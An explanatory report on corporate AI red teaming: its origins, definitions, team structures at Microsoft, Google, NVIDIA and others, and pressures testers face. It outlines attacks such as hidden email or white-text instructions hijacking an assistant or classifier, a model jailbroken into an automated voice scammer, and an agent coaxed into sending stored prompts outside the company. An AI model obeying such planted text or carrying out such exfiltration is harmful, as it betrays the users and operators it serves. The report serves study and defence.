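# How large companies red-team their AI systems

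## What AI red teaming means in a company

An AI red team is a group that an organisation assigns to attack its own AI systems to find failures before outsiders do. Its members imitate the people who will use the product, including hostile users, such as a thief after customer records, and well-meaning users who ask an ordinary question and get a dangerous answer. The red team reports what went wrong, and the product team, which builds the system, fixes it. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes this division of work at Microsoft, whose AI red team dates from 2018. The red team there only identifies risks, and product teams have the resources to fix them.

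### From war games to computer security

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in "red teaming" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game of the Prussian army in the early nineteenth century, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the National Security Agency applied the idea to computers by having independent evaluators play the attacker against classified systems and report the weaknesses they found.

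Computer security kept the terms *red team* and *blue team*, and the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives their usual meanings. Its *red team* entry describes a group that imitates a potential adversary to show what a successful attack would do and which defences work. Its *Red Team Blue Team Approach* entry describes a blue team that defends the organisation over a significant period and in realistic working conditions. A blue team has to protect every way into a system, while a red team picks a goal and needs only one way in. Defenders also rely on their own understanding of the system, which may be wrong in ways they can't see themselves.

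### What the team attacks

A *model* is the trained network alone. During training, software repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, using examples. A *language model* learns from text, and it writes an answer by repeatedly estimating which word or word fragment is likely to come next and adding one.

A model trained only to continue text will continue a harmful request about as readily as a harmless one. Developers therefore add *safety training*, which is meant to make the model refuse harmful requests or handle them safely. This training changes how the model tends to respond without giving it fixed rules. A *jailbreak* is a user input that gets the model to produce what its safety training should prevent.

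*Prompt injection* is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions in place of those of its developer or user. It works because the developer's rules, the user's question and any attached document all reach the model as text, and language models are poor at telling which parts they should treat as commands. In *indirect prompt injection* the attacker hides the text in material that the system reads. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of an assistant that summarises a user's email. A scammer sends a message containing a hidden instruction, and the assistant puts a malicious link into its summary. The user has done nothing unusual. (Microsoft's name for this is cross-prompt injection.)

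An *agent* is an AI system that uses tools to take actions such as running code or sending messages. A successful injection can do more harm when the system is an agent. A summariser can show its user a bad link, but an agent with access to the user's mailbox might forward the emails in it.

Models that only classify things have their own weakness, the *adversarial example*, an input that someone has altered, often slightly, so that the model misclassifies it. Researchers have studied adversarial examples for over a decade but have made little progress in fixing the weakness, according to *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025).

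Customers usually use an AI model as part of a *system*, which also includes filters, data sources, tools, code and servers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot, which a developer makes by combining a general-purpose model with content filters and a user interface. Testing only the model can make the system seem more or less safe than it is. A filter may block a harmful answer from the model, or the product may leak information even when the model behaves perfectly. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a flaw of the second kind in GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot, where an eavesdropper could reconstruct a reply from the lengths of its encrypted pieces. Safety training would not have prevented this, because the fault lay in how the data travelled.

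The damage also comes in two kinds. A *security harm* is damage to data, accounts or infrastructure, such as stolen files or unauthorised access. A *safety harm* is damage done by what the AI says or does, such as dangerous instructions, bias or bad advice to a person in distress. The terms describe the result rather than the method, and prompt injection can lead to either. A safety harm can also occur without an attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues judge that harmful content is probably a worse failure when it reaches a user who never sought it than when someone worked to extract the same content. They complain that most safety research nonetheless assumes a hostile user.

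### Why the same input fails only sometimes

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software running it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities instead of always taking the most likely. A different choice early in the answer can change the rest of it. A reply that opens with an apology tends to end as a refusal, while one that opens with agreement tends to comply. The same input can therefore succeed as an attack on one attempt and fail on the next, even though nothing else has changed.

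Suppose a prompt gets a harmful answer 2% of the time. A tester who tries it once will very likely see a refusal and record a pass. The chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* independent tries is 1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ, or about 64% for 50 tries and 95% for 150. If customers send a million such prompts, about 20,000 will get the harmful answer. Even 50 tries without a failure would not prove that the model always handles the prompt safely, since a prompt with a true failure rate of nearly 6% will still pass all 50 one time in twenty.

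A single response reveals almost nothing about some harms. When Microsoft's team tested an image generator for gender bias, it wrote prompts about people such as a secretary and a boss without specifying their sex, sent each prompt 50 times, and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. If all 50 pictures of a boss showed a man, that would be evidence of bias.

Ordinary software flaws are easier to diagnose than harmful responses from a language model. Sinha and colleagues describe these flaws as mostly isolated mistakes, such as a badly set access control, and an engineer can often correct one with a small code change. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that such flaws are usually reproducible and explainable, and that their severity is easy to judge. When a language model gives a harmful response, the tester may not know how often it will recur, why it happened, which other prompts would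 have the same effect, or even whether a colleague would call it harmful.

Bullwinkel and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental work suggesting that if a language model has any chance of producing an output, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it. If that is right, every model has flaws, and it is more useful to ask how often a flaw appears and how much effort it takes to trigger. Red teams therefore report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a grader (the person or model judging the responses) counts as successful.

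### One chatbot, three tests

Imagine an online pharmacy is about to launch a chatbot that answers questions about medicines, reads product pages and customer reviews, and looks up a customer's past orders.

The definitions in NIST's *penetration testing* entry all describe an attempt to defeat a system's security features, typically under agreed constraints. A tester might alter the order number in a request to see whether the server returns another customer's prescription, or look for an outdated software component. The tester also looks for combinations of small weaknesses, because two together may give access that neither gives alone. If the chatbot tells a customer to take twice the safe dose, a penetration test would probably overlook it, because no security feature has been defeated.

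A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test inputs with a fixed way of scoring the answers. The pharmacy might run a thousand questions about overdoses, drug misuse and self-harm, and find that the chatbot handles 97% of them acceptably. That score is very useful for comparison, because the company can put the same questions to a rival model or to next month's version. But it covers only the problems that the people who wrote the questions thought of.

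A red team would start with a harm the pharmacy wants to prevent, such as a stranger reading a customer's prescription history, and work backwards to the ways it could happen. One member might plant an instruction in a product review and wait for the chatbot to read it. Another might pose as a grieving customer over twenty messages to see whether the chatbot's advice gets worse. They would also use penetration testing methods where those were easier. The team would then report the failures it found, each with the steps that led to it and, ideally, an estimate of how often it happens. The report won't include a score that can be fairly compared with another company's.

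The line between red teaming and penetration testing is blurry. Under one of NIST's definitions, penetration testers mimic real attacks, which is close to what red teams do. In conventional security, the difference is largely that red teaming is broader. Majumdar and colleagues describe red-team operations that pursue a set objective, may include deceiving staff or entering buildings, and test whether the defenders notice and respond.

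Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft argue that benchmark datasets "measure preexisting notions of harm", so they can't be relied on when a model gains an ability whose dangers nobody has yet worked out. Their example of such an ability is persuasion. They jailbroke a language model into accepting the role of a scammer, then connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software, creating an automated scammer that could hold a spoken conversation. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports a discovery that supports the argument even better. People testing GPT-4o's voice mode found that the model sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice without being asked. It is hard to see how a benchmark of written questions could have revealed this.

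General benchmarks also don't account for the context in which a model is used. The same model may help with short stories in one product and summarise patient records in another, but its benchmark score is the same for both.

These cases support the claim that red teams can find new kinds of harm, but they don't show how often that happens, and the companies chose which cases to publish. Bullwinkel and colleagues also give no figure for how many people the scam demonstration would fool. Getting one would take a repeatable test, more like a benchmark. Red teaming and benchmarking also contribute to each other. At Microsoft, other teams run the standard safety benchmarks, and red-team findings can inform new ones. Ahmad and colleagues likewise describe turning what human testers find into automated evaluations, and see most value in human testing where no reliable benchmark exists yet.

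### The dispute over the term

Not everyone would call all of this red teaming. The best-known official definition came from President Biden's executive order on AI, *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities" in any system that runs wholly or partly on AI. The flaws could include discriminatory outputs and unforeseen behaviour as well as security holes. Under the order, dedicated teams using adversarial methods would "most often" do the testing, so a test could qualify without them.

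President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Later that year, Majumdar and colleagues still gave a close paraphrase of its wording as the field's working definition.

Security specialists objected to the breadth of the definition while the order was in force. In the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order*, Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra pointed out that red teaming traditionally means emulating an attacker, but the order used the term for many kinds of test. Penetration tests, automated scans and bug bounties work differently, and a company that calls them all red teaming may assume that one can replace another. The definition also mattered legally, because the order required developers of the most powerful models to report red-team results to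 the government.

Sinha and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, make the fullest case for the narrow meaning. They argue that adversary emulation is "the defining feature of red-teaming" and that a real adversary attacks the weakest point, whether it is in the model or in ordinary code. A team that tests only one of the two is therefore not emulating a real adversary. They draw on a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on conventional security red teams. None of the conventional teams had exploited an AI component, and the AI teams reported no scanning for ordinary weaknesses. This gap in the published literature doesn't hold for every company. Microsoft's AI red team describes scanning the services behind a video application and finding a conventional flaw there.

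Sinha and colleagues describe and reject the opposing view that AI is fundamentally different from other software and that security habits would impose the wrong structure on a young field. Majumdar and colleagues want a broad meaning for a different reason. They see red teaming as a critical-thinking exercise that should begin before anyone builds anything, with questions such as whether the problem needs AI at all. They consider hunting for clever ways to break a finished model a small part of the job.

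Practitioners also disagree about what red teaming means. In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), one participant described it as simulating hackers, and a risk manager compared it to content moderation done in advance. A third participant worked from an assigned list of keywords, with discussion confined to the list.

The narrow definition doesn't fit harms that need no attacker, such as a chatbot answering a suicidal user badly. Sinha and colleagues want such harms tested, with psychologists on hand, but their reasoning about an attacker's weakest route doesn't help testers work out how. The broad definition is too loose, since almost any organised test satisfies it. Microsoft's practice suggests a workable middle. Its team always names the actor it is imitating, who can be a scammer or a typical user. Testers still have to ask who would do this and why, but the person need not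 be hostile. "Red team" has that meaning in the rest of this report.

When a company says only that it red-teamed a product, it could mean a keyword list or a full attack on the live application. Some developers publish more in a *system card*, a report on a model's testing, risks and safeguards. Ahmad and colleagues list what such a disclosure may contain, including which versions the testers had and when, what categories of harm they looked for, and their backgrounds.

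## How company red teams began and how generative models changed them

### Microsoft's first team

Microsoft's AI red team grew out of the company's existing red-teaming work. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that it became official in 2018, and its founder, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, gives the same year in SC Media's *An inside look at Microsoft’s AI Red Team*. CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026), which draws on an interview with him, puts the launch in 2019. The earlier date has better support because it comes from the team's own members, though the team may not have had a clear start date. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) credited the routine security testing of the company's AI to a group called Azure Trustworthy Machine Learning, where Siva Kumar was principal lead.

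At first the red team looked for conventional security flaws and for adversarial examples that could evade classical machine-learning models, such as those used to filter spam or detect fraud. Siva Kumar told CSO Online that in 2019 he would have described his job as imitating nation states and "advanced persistent threats", which are skilled groups that stay hidden in a network for a long time. He worried about security harms, including attacks that corrupted a system's results or knocked it offline.

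Few people did this work, and the joke at the time was that the whole field would fit on a 14-foot catamaran. Researchers had already altered a picture of a panda so that an image classifier labelled it a gibbon, but Siva Kumar recalls that people in industry assumed the problem didn't apply to their own systems. Microsoft surveyed 28 organisations and found that 25 lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning. The survey was small, and Microsoft was offering a remedy when it published the results, but they fit Siva Kumar's recollection.

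To address this, Microsoft and MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix with 11 other organisations in October 2020. It used the same layout as ATT&CK, MITRE's widely used catalogue of what intruders do at each stage of an attack, so that security analysts wouldn't have to learn a new system. Microsoft and MITRE filled it with attacks they had checked would work on AI in commercial use.

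Two of Microsoft's observations from that work still matter for red teams. First, attackers who stole a model usually wanted it to help them evade the original. With a copy on their own computer, they can try altered inputs as often as they like without anyone noticing, then use the ones that work against the original. Second, attackers combined methods, using phishing emails to get into a network and adversarial examples once inside.

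In spring 2021 the partners released a second version and renamed it MITRE ATLAS, short for Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems. Eidson writes in *MITRE ATLAS Takes on AI System Theft* that MITRE hoped a stronger name would encourage more people to use ATLAS. New contributors, including the security companies McAfee and Palo Alto Networks, supplied more case studies. Google and NVIDIA both referred to ATLAS when they described their red teams in 2023.

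Microsoft's other early contribution was Counterfit, a free tool for attacking AI models. It began as a collection of scripts, each written for one model, and the team turned them into a general program for running published attack algorithms. Counterfit could attack models that worked on text, images or other data, and testers could repeat attacks after a repair to see whether the model had become harder to fool. Microsoft used it to replay techniques from the threat matrix against its own live services, and was also trying it on models still in development.

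Microsoft released its Counterfit tool on 3 May 2021, according to *New Blog Post* (JasonCohen1892, 2021), a notice on the company's community forum. Microsoft later gave the year as 2020, but its release announcement cites a report from January 2021, so 2021 must be right. In December 2021 the company updated the tool and published a framework for auditing AI security, which it announced in *Best practices for AI security risk management* (Microsoft, 2021).

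### Facebook, Google, NVIDIA and the AI developers

Facebook, now Meta, founded its AI red team in 2019, according to *From Google To Nvidia, Tech Giants Have Hired Hackers To Break AI* (Shrivastava, 2023), a Forbes article based on interviews with red-team leaders at four companies. Facebook named Cristian Canton Ferrer as the team's leader in an account of its deepfake detection contest, but did not say when the team began.

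Canton's team started with different concerns from Microsoft's. His RSA Conference speaker biography, *Cristian Canton*, describes a team concerned with weaknesses in AI, and misuses of it, that relate to misinformation and election interference. The team ran internal contests called "risk-a-thons", in which hackers tried to get hate speech, nudity, misinformation and deepfakes past the filters on Facebook and Instagram. Both companies were testing whether a classifier could be evaded, but when a social network's filter fails, people see abuse or lies even if no server is at risk. Red teams were therefore already dealing with more than security before chatbots arrived, though this was less true of Microsoft's team than of Facebook's.

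Google described its AI red team in July 2023 in *Why Red Teams Play a Central Role in Helping Organizations Secure AI*, a report by Daniel Fabian, who headed the company's red teams, and Jacob Crisp. Fabian and Crisp (2023) give no founding date and write only that Google had adapted red teaming to new technology, including AI, over the previous decade. Shrivastava reports that the company set the team up as a separate group in early or mid-2023. Both accounts can be true if Google's ordinary red team had been attacking AI systems before the company gave the work to a dedicated group.

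The new team's mission was to simulate attackers who target Google's AI. Its members took attacks from academic papers, many of which work only in a laboratory, and adapted them to see what they would do to real products. Fabian and Crisp list six types:

- prompt attacks, which cover what this report calls prompt injection
- extracting private information from training data
- planting a hidden trigger, or backdoor, in a model
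- adversarial examples
- poisoning the training data
- stealing the model

The list mixes threats to classifiers with threats to language models, and one of its examples combines the two. An email service uses a language model to sort messages into phishing and legitimate mail. A scammer adds a paragraph in white text on a white background, telling the model to call the message legitimate. The scammer has the same aim as in the old evasion attacks but only has to write an instruction.

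Google also used "red teaming" more narrowly than Microsoft eventually did. Fabian and Crisp reserve the term for simulating an attacker's pursuit of a specific goal from start to finish. They call the search for prompts that produce bad answers "adversarial testing" and expect product engineers to do an adequate amount of it themselves. The division may have been less strict in practice, since Fabian's team also tested Google's chatbot Bard for offensive content before the company added features such as new languages.

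NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, introduced its team a month before Google did. *Introduction to the NVIDIA AI Red Team* (Pearce and Lucas, 2023), a post dated 14 June 2023, likewise does not give the date the team began. The team combined security specialists with data scientists and was part of the company's information security department. It already covered "harm and abuse" as well as technical weaknesses. NVIDIA acknowledged that harm and abuse scenarios were unfamiliar to many security practitioners and that a responsible AI team could handle them, but it preferred to have all the skills on the same team or on neighbouring ones.

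It is harder to date when red teaming began at OpenAI and Anthropic. Shrivastava reports that in the autumn of 2022, a month before ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI hired Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Kenya, as one of about 50 outside experts to test the chatbot. While looking for stereotypes about Africans and Muslims, Gollo got it to list ways to kill a Nigerian. OpenAI removed that response before the launch. Anthropic was among eight companies that let hackers attack their models at the DEF CON conference in Las Vegas in August 2023. Either company may have begun red teaming before these tests. By June 2026, CSO Online listed both among the companies with dedicated red teams.

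### Why the old tools stopped working

Microsoft's red team got access to GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Siva Kumar writes in his SC Media column that the team's tools, list of known failures and working methods were useless on the new model: "In essence, we had to start all over again." He gave CSO Online a similar account, adding that the team's tool "broke" and that attacks developed for earlier systems had no effect on large language models.

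He doesn't explain the technical reason in either place, but the way evasion tools work suggests one. Such a tool changes an input slightly, checks the label or score that the classifier returns, and repeats until the label is wrong. The classifier's output shows whether the attack has worked. A language model produces free text instead of a label, and a program can't easily tell whether that text is dangerous, biased or merely odd, so someone has to judge it. A plain request, without any careful alteration, may also be enough to get a harmful answer, and a conversation can go wrong gradually without any single message looking like an attack.

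The older skills remained useful for other jobs. In his conference talk *AIRT Wrapped* (Bryan, 2024), Pete Bryan, a leader of the Microsoft team, divided its work into three kinds. The first used traditional security methods on everything from the application to its servers, the second used the adversarial machine learning of the early years, and the third focused on a generative model's inputs and outputs. The third was new and drew on the broadest range of skills.

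### Ordinary users as attackers

Fooling a fraud detector usually takes technical skill, but anyone who can type can try to trick a chatbot. Microsoft's team therefore also began regularly imitating a user whom Siva Kumar calls "a teenager with a potty mouth". According to CSO Online, which gives no count, curious users without particular expertise discovered many of the most significant jailbreaks and prompt injections.

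Siva Kumar's team searched places where people swap jailbreaks, including 4chan, Reddit and Discord, for adversarial suffixes, which are strings of text that researchers generate by algorithm to defeat a model's safeguards. It found none. The popular jailbreaks were written in ordinary language, such as "Do Anything Now". But forums only show what people choose to share, and a skilled attacker has good reason to keep a working method secret. The scan therefore supports taking casual users seriously, but gives less reason to dismiss sophisticated ones.

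The DEF CON event applied the same idea on a large scale. More than 2,000 people took part, and in nearly 17,000 conversations they found about 2,700 flaws across the eight companies' models. Shrivastava reports that the companies were reluctant at first, mainly because they feared for their reputations, and agreed once the organisers promised to hide which model was which. The total is a poor guide to how dangerous the models were, because it includes both cases where a model contradicted itself and cases where it gave instructions for spying on someone.

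Microsoft's testers also began to imitate well-meaning users. When testing Bing Chat, a chatbot built into the company's search engine, they looked for ways to attack the product and for harmful content that regular users might encounter by accident.

### Safety joins security

The people who knew most about those accidental harms worked elsewhere in Microsoft, in a research group under Forough Poursabzi that was studying whether generative AI could do harm, whether or not people intended it. Siva Kumar had recruited security experts in 2018, as the company did for its other red teams. Ray reports in *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe*, a feature Microsoft published in July 2024, that the two groups merged and the combined team added specialists such as a neuroscientist and a linguist.

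There was also a practical reason to merge the teams. Bryan points out that a jailbreak can help an attacker steal data when the model has tools. Two separate teams might each find half of such an attack without realizing how serious it was.

Bing Chat shows how the joint work ran. Responsible AI experts first tested GPT-4 alone, before Microsoft developed the product. This early testing could show what the model was capable of and how people might misuse it. Later, dozens of security and responsible AI experts spent hundreds of hours on Bing Chat itself, with the whole search experience as their target. Microsoft used their findings to decide which risks to measure and what safeguards to build before the release in February 2023. (Bing Chat still gave some users abusive replies afterwards, as The Decoder's *Microsoft explains how it's Red Teaming GPT-4 and other AI models* recalls.)

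The wider remit included problems new to security teams. Testers now checked whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, and how a chatbot responded to a person upset by the death of a pet. Siva Kumar concedes that the industry handles traditional security failures better than psychological and social harms, because it has had longer to learn about security failures.

### How much Microsoft tested

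By October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products, as Bullwinkel and colleagues report. Their count starts in 2021. SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products* gives the breakdown:

| Type of product | Share of products tested |
|---|---|
| Apps and features | 45% |
| Models | 24% |
| Plugins (add-ons that extend another product) | 16% |
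| Copilots (Microsoft's AI assistants) | 15% |

About three-quarters of the products were systems built around a model, and the rest were models alone. These percentages count products, not the time each took, and a new flagship model may well have needed far more work than a small feature.

In 2021 the team worked mainly on the security of applications. Over the following years it devoted a growing share of its operations to finding safety harms, but it still tested for data theft, leaked passwords and ways to run an attacker's code on Microsoft's machines.

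Most of the growth seems to have come late. Bryan said in 2024 that the team had tested about 100 systems in the past year alone and had doubled in size. Combined with the paper's total, this would mean that nearly all the testing since 2021 happened in a single year. Bryan may have counted several systems for some of the products in the paper's total, but a steep rise is plausible either way because Microsoft was adding AI to many of its products. By August 2023, it had also promised independent red teaming of every high-risk AI system before deployment. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that the volume made purely manual testing impractical.

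Siva Kumar also claims that the team has tested every flagship Copilot, every flagship model on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, and every release of Phi, Microsoft's family of small language models. He doesn't say how thorough each test was.

### The move to agents

Bing Chat had already begun to combine a chatbot with other software by connecting a language model to a search engine. In the products that followed, Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a shift towards models with access to tools and databases, and then towards agents. Each tool or database connected to a model gives an attacker another way into the system.

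In an example from Bryan's talk, an assistant can remember earlier prompts and run code, and an attacker leads it step by step to send the stored prompts to a computer outside the company. The attack depends on the model complying with the requests, which is a weakness of AI, and on the code being able to reach the open internet, which any security engineer would recognise as a mistake. Bryan listed complex agents among the things his team expected to face next.

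They soon took up much of the field's attention. The autumn 2025 posts on NVIDIA's *AI Red Team* page cover agentic tools for programmers and the danger of running model-written code. One post describes the stages of an attack on an AI application, because NVIDIA considered traditional security models incomplete for such systems.

By June 2026, CSO Online's interviewees were treating agents as a separate category. Ian Swanson of Palo Alto Networks and Tom Gillis of Cisco both argued for testing AI behaviour or updating defences more or less continuously, because models and the systems around them change quickly. Their companies sell security products and would benefit if customers agreed, but the reasoning is sound, since an agent's test results may no longer hold once someone connects it to a new tool.

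Agents have also brought the Microsoft team back towards the conventional security work it came from. Bryan told CSO Online that agents combine all the risks of traditional software with all the security and safety risks of AI, and that this is pushing conventional and AI red teams together. At Microsoft the two work more closely than before but remain separate organisations.

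## Who does the testing and who decides

A company that wants an AI red team has to decide where to put it, whom to hire and how much testing to give to outsiders. These decisions affect what the team finds. Security engineers will probably spot a leaked password sooner than bad advice to a grieving user, and testers who report to the head of a product may be reluctant to delay it.

### Where the team sits

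One option is to put testers inside each product group. They know the product and its customers, can raise problems while the design is still easy to change, and work next to the engineers who will have to fix them. But working closely with developers can narrow what testers try. In an interview for *Organization Matters*, a university researcher said that red-teamers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for flaws from that angle, which leads them into the existing defences and makes them less creative.

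A central team can take an attack that worked on one product and try it on the next. It also doesn't answer to the person whose launch it might delay. But it has to learn each product from scratch, and even a very large company has a limited number of expert red-teamers.

Microsoft chose a central team, which Ray describes as separate from the people who build the technology. Tori Westerhoff, who leads its operations, called it an "indicator light" in *AI Testing and Evaluation*, a Microsoft Research podcast episode. Her team shows that something is wrong, other groups measure how serious it is, and product engineers and platform-security staff fix it. The team's work also goes directly to top executives, which should make it harder for a product manager to bury a finding but does not by itself give the team the power to stop a release.

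Even so, Microsoft depends on people outside the central team. Westerhoff credits colleagues across the company who know a particular market or how customers use a product. Google likewise expects its product engineers to do some adversarial testing, and it has divided the rest among several groups. Tech Brew (2022) described one of them, a fairness-testing programme called ProFair within the central Responsible Innovation team. ProFair's testers first considered what a product was for and who would use it, including people its designers hadn't had in mind. They then worked out how to stress-test it for problems related to a user's religion, gender or sexual orientation.

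Companies also differ on how closely to tie the AI red team to the cybersecurity red team. Google has a dedicated AI red team that regularly works with its traditional one. Fabian and Rosenblatt (2026), in *How Google Does It*, explain that real attackers will use any weakness that gets them to their goal, whichever department it belongs to. Some attacks on AI are possible only from inside the company's network. To test these, the traditional red team might break into an internal computer and work its way towards the systems that train a model, where the AI specialists would take over.

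Google's AI red team also draws on other groups' knowledge. Threat-intelligence staff, including those at Google's security subsidiary Mandiant, track what attackers are doing now. The Trust and Safety team does its own red teaming for abusive content, and Google DeepMind contributes new research on attacks.

The main argument for keeping AI and cybersecurity red teams separate is that AI risks get more attention. Attacks on AI change quickly, and a team with no other duties has time to keep up with them. Its testers can also take a concern about a chatbot's medical advice to a manager who isn't busy with network intrusions. Microsoft's two red teams are still separate organisations, though Pete Bryan of the AI team expects the distinction to fade. He told CSO Online that using AI in red teaming will eventually be so normal that nobody will mention it.

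NVIDIA put its AI red team inside the information security department and added data scientists. Meta's team began with misinformation and election interference, which at Google would be closer to Trust and Safety's work. OpenAI and Anthropic also have dedicated teams, though OpenAI's account of its red teaming is mainly about the outsiders it recruits. The companies explain why they chose these arrangements, but without comparing how many flaws each one finds.

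### Who is on the team

Many attacks need no advanced training. Fabian and Rosenblatt write that attacking AI is closer to social engineering (talking a person into breaking the rules) than to exploiting a fault in code. They add that prompt injection doesn't take a doctorate in computer science and mathematics. Westerhoff, who studied cognitive neuroscience, says that the role of manipulation in chat first drew her to the job.

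Specialists are most useful for judging the answers. In his column for SC Media, Siva Kumar of Microsoft mentions checking that a model won't produce a recipe for turning botulinum toxin into an aerosol. It takes someone with the right training to tell whether the model's reply is dangerous or nonsense. Microsoft's team includes a bioweapons specialist for such questions, and CSO Online reports that it also has a psychologist and a linguist. Siva Kumar says the team also includes military veterans, people who have been in prison and people who never finished college.

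The language of a test can change its result. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes a researcher who asked a model, in English and in Chinese, whether using a phone for a long time would affect his eyesight. The English answer warned that it would inevitably ruin his sight and added, sarcastically, that going blind now would save trouble later. The Chinese answer told him not to worry and to use the phone as much as he liked. A tester who could read only one of the two languages would have missed one of these bad answers. Members of Microsoft's team speak 17 languages between them, a small fraction of those its customers speak.

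But experts can't stand in for users. One participant in *Organization Matters* worked on an AI therapy app, and his company had invited psychologists to help. They recommended standard questionnaires, which were sound, but people found them confusing or irritating when an AI asked the questions, so the company had to shorten them. The study also found that red-teamers rarely used research on real users. When the interviewers asked whom they were trying to protect, they gave vague answers, ranging from teenagers to "only consumers" of their company's platform.

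### What red-teamers say about their influence

Most of what companies publish describes how a red team should work. For *Organization Matters*, three researchers at Syracuse University interviewed 17 people in China about how it works in practice. They found the first participants through networks such as LinkedIn and WeChat, then asked them to suggest others. Five of the 17 were university researchers and two worked for outsourcing companies. The rest included in-house testers, engineers who did red teaming on top of another job, and a product manager. Participants were 26 years old on average, more than half had been red teaming for less than a year, and only two were women.

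The researchers used two trial interviews to improve their questions, then held 15 more, which lasted 46 minutes on average. Two researchers labelled passages in the transcripts and grouped the labels into themes. The study can show how red teaming goes wrong but not how often, because it included only 17 people, some of them recruited by other participants.

Eleven participants said red teaming came after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before the public release. Changes are expensive by then, so a serious finding is bad news for almost everyone else at the company. One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss was already hinting that they should let the blue team win because it would save a lot of trouble later.

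While attacking a weather-forecasting system, another tester's team found a way to pause the sensors that fed the AI, and it generated false reports of weather disasters. The managers first thought the reports might make good social media material. Later they were furious and ordered the team to stop. The flaw was in the system's basic design, and the defenders had no way to fix it.

A third participant tested an app that lets people try on clothes and make-up virtually. Early results did not meet Apple's App Store requirements for release, and people at her company joked that the product director and the red team were always on opposite sides.

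The red teams were also small and had little standing. Most had between four and fifteen members, and the defenders usually outnumbered them. On one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. An intern might hesitate to tell a senior engineer that a design is wrong. Some companies hardly had a separate red team, because the same people carried out the attacks and worked out the repairs.

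Regulation didn't necessarily help. An engineer at an online retailer said her company aimed to be "the second least" compliant on AI safety. She thought regulators were unlikely to single the company out and that being the safest would make the product worse for customers. A risk expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them, a test that can find only what is already on the list.

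The participants' employers are anonymous, and the lists of sensitive terms reflect Chinese rules, so these accounts can't be taken as descriptions of Microsoft or Google. The retailer's engineer thought Microsoft and Baidu could take security more seriously because they were already ahead, though she was judging from outside. But finding a flaw a week before launch is awkward in any country. The researchers recommend starting red teaming early, continuing it throughout development and basing it on research with users, including hostile and vulnerable ones.

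### Contractors and the strain of the work

Testers hired from an outside company may not be independent. Two participants described pressure to let the blue team win, and they were the only two who worked for outsourcing companies. Contractors want repeat business, so their managers have a reason to keep the client happy.

Companies also use contractors to handle volume. The retailer's engineer described "a massive, third-party team" that labelled harmful output purely for compliance. One outsourcing company sought out particularly aggressive users to play the attackers alongside its professional testers. This may produce more realistic attacks, but it won't reveal much about how a product treats someone who is frightened or confused.

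People have to review the output of these attacks, some of which is violent or pornographic. Most of the companies in *Organization Matters* offered no formal psychological support. One tester said that his employer gave some guidance in meetings but left staff responsible for their own mental health. A university researcher called the repetitive labelling of harmful content mentally exhausting. He also saw a chicken-and-egg problem, because people do this labelling to train the automated tools that might one day do it for them.

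The retailer's engineer said her team's work on AI-generated pornography had passed from men to women. Some of the men were uncomfortable with the images and moved to other work or left, and managers considered women more stable and less likely to quit. The study presents this as part of a broader pattern in which low-status workers get the most harmful tasks. That may be right, but the evidence for the shift from men to women comes mainly from her account of one company.

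Ahmad and colleagues at OpenAI warn that thinking like an attacker and handling harmful content can cause psychological harm to outside testers, especially those from marginalised groups. They recommend mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent, but don't report how many testers used such help or whether it worked. They also expect automated methods to reduce the time people spend reading unpleasant output.

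*Organization Matters* describes a therapy-app company whose staff met users face to face if they showed signs of distress while trying out the app, and arranged for a counsellor to follow up. The company saw this as its duty because the users were helping it test the system. Its existing work with counselling institutions made this easier, but the same approach could be extended to paid testers.

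### The people who write the test data

Testers often begin with a red-team dataset, a collection of prompts or conversations intended to draw harmful answers from a model. Whoever writes the dataset has already decided what counts as harm. To learn how people make those decisions, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues searched Hugging Face and Papers with Code, two websites where researchers share their work, for people who had made or used such datasets.

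The researchers found 107 suitable candidates, ranked them by how often others had downloaded, bookmarked or cited their work, and invited 76. Twenty-two agreed to an interview of 40 to 60 minutes. Of these, twelve had created their own datasets and ten had reused existing ones. The interviewers read each person's publications beforehand and asked about specific choices in them, which made it harder for interviewees to give an idealised account.

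Fifteen of the 22 participants were PhD students, and only three of the 16 people invited from industry took part. The study is therefore better evidence about research than about what happens inside large companies. The two do overlap, since 19 of the 107 datasets and code collections from which the researchers recruited came from industry alone, and another 34 came from companies working with universities.

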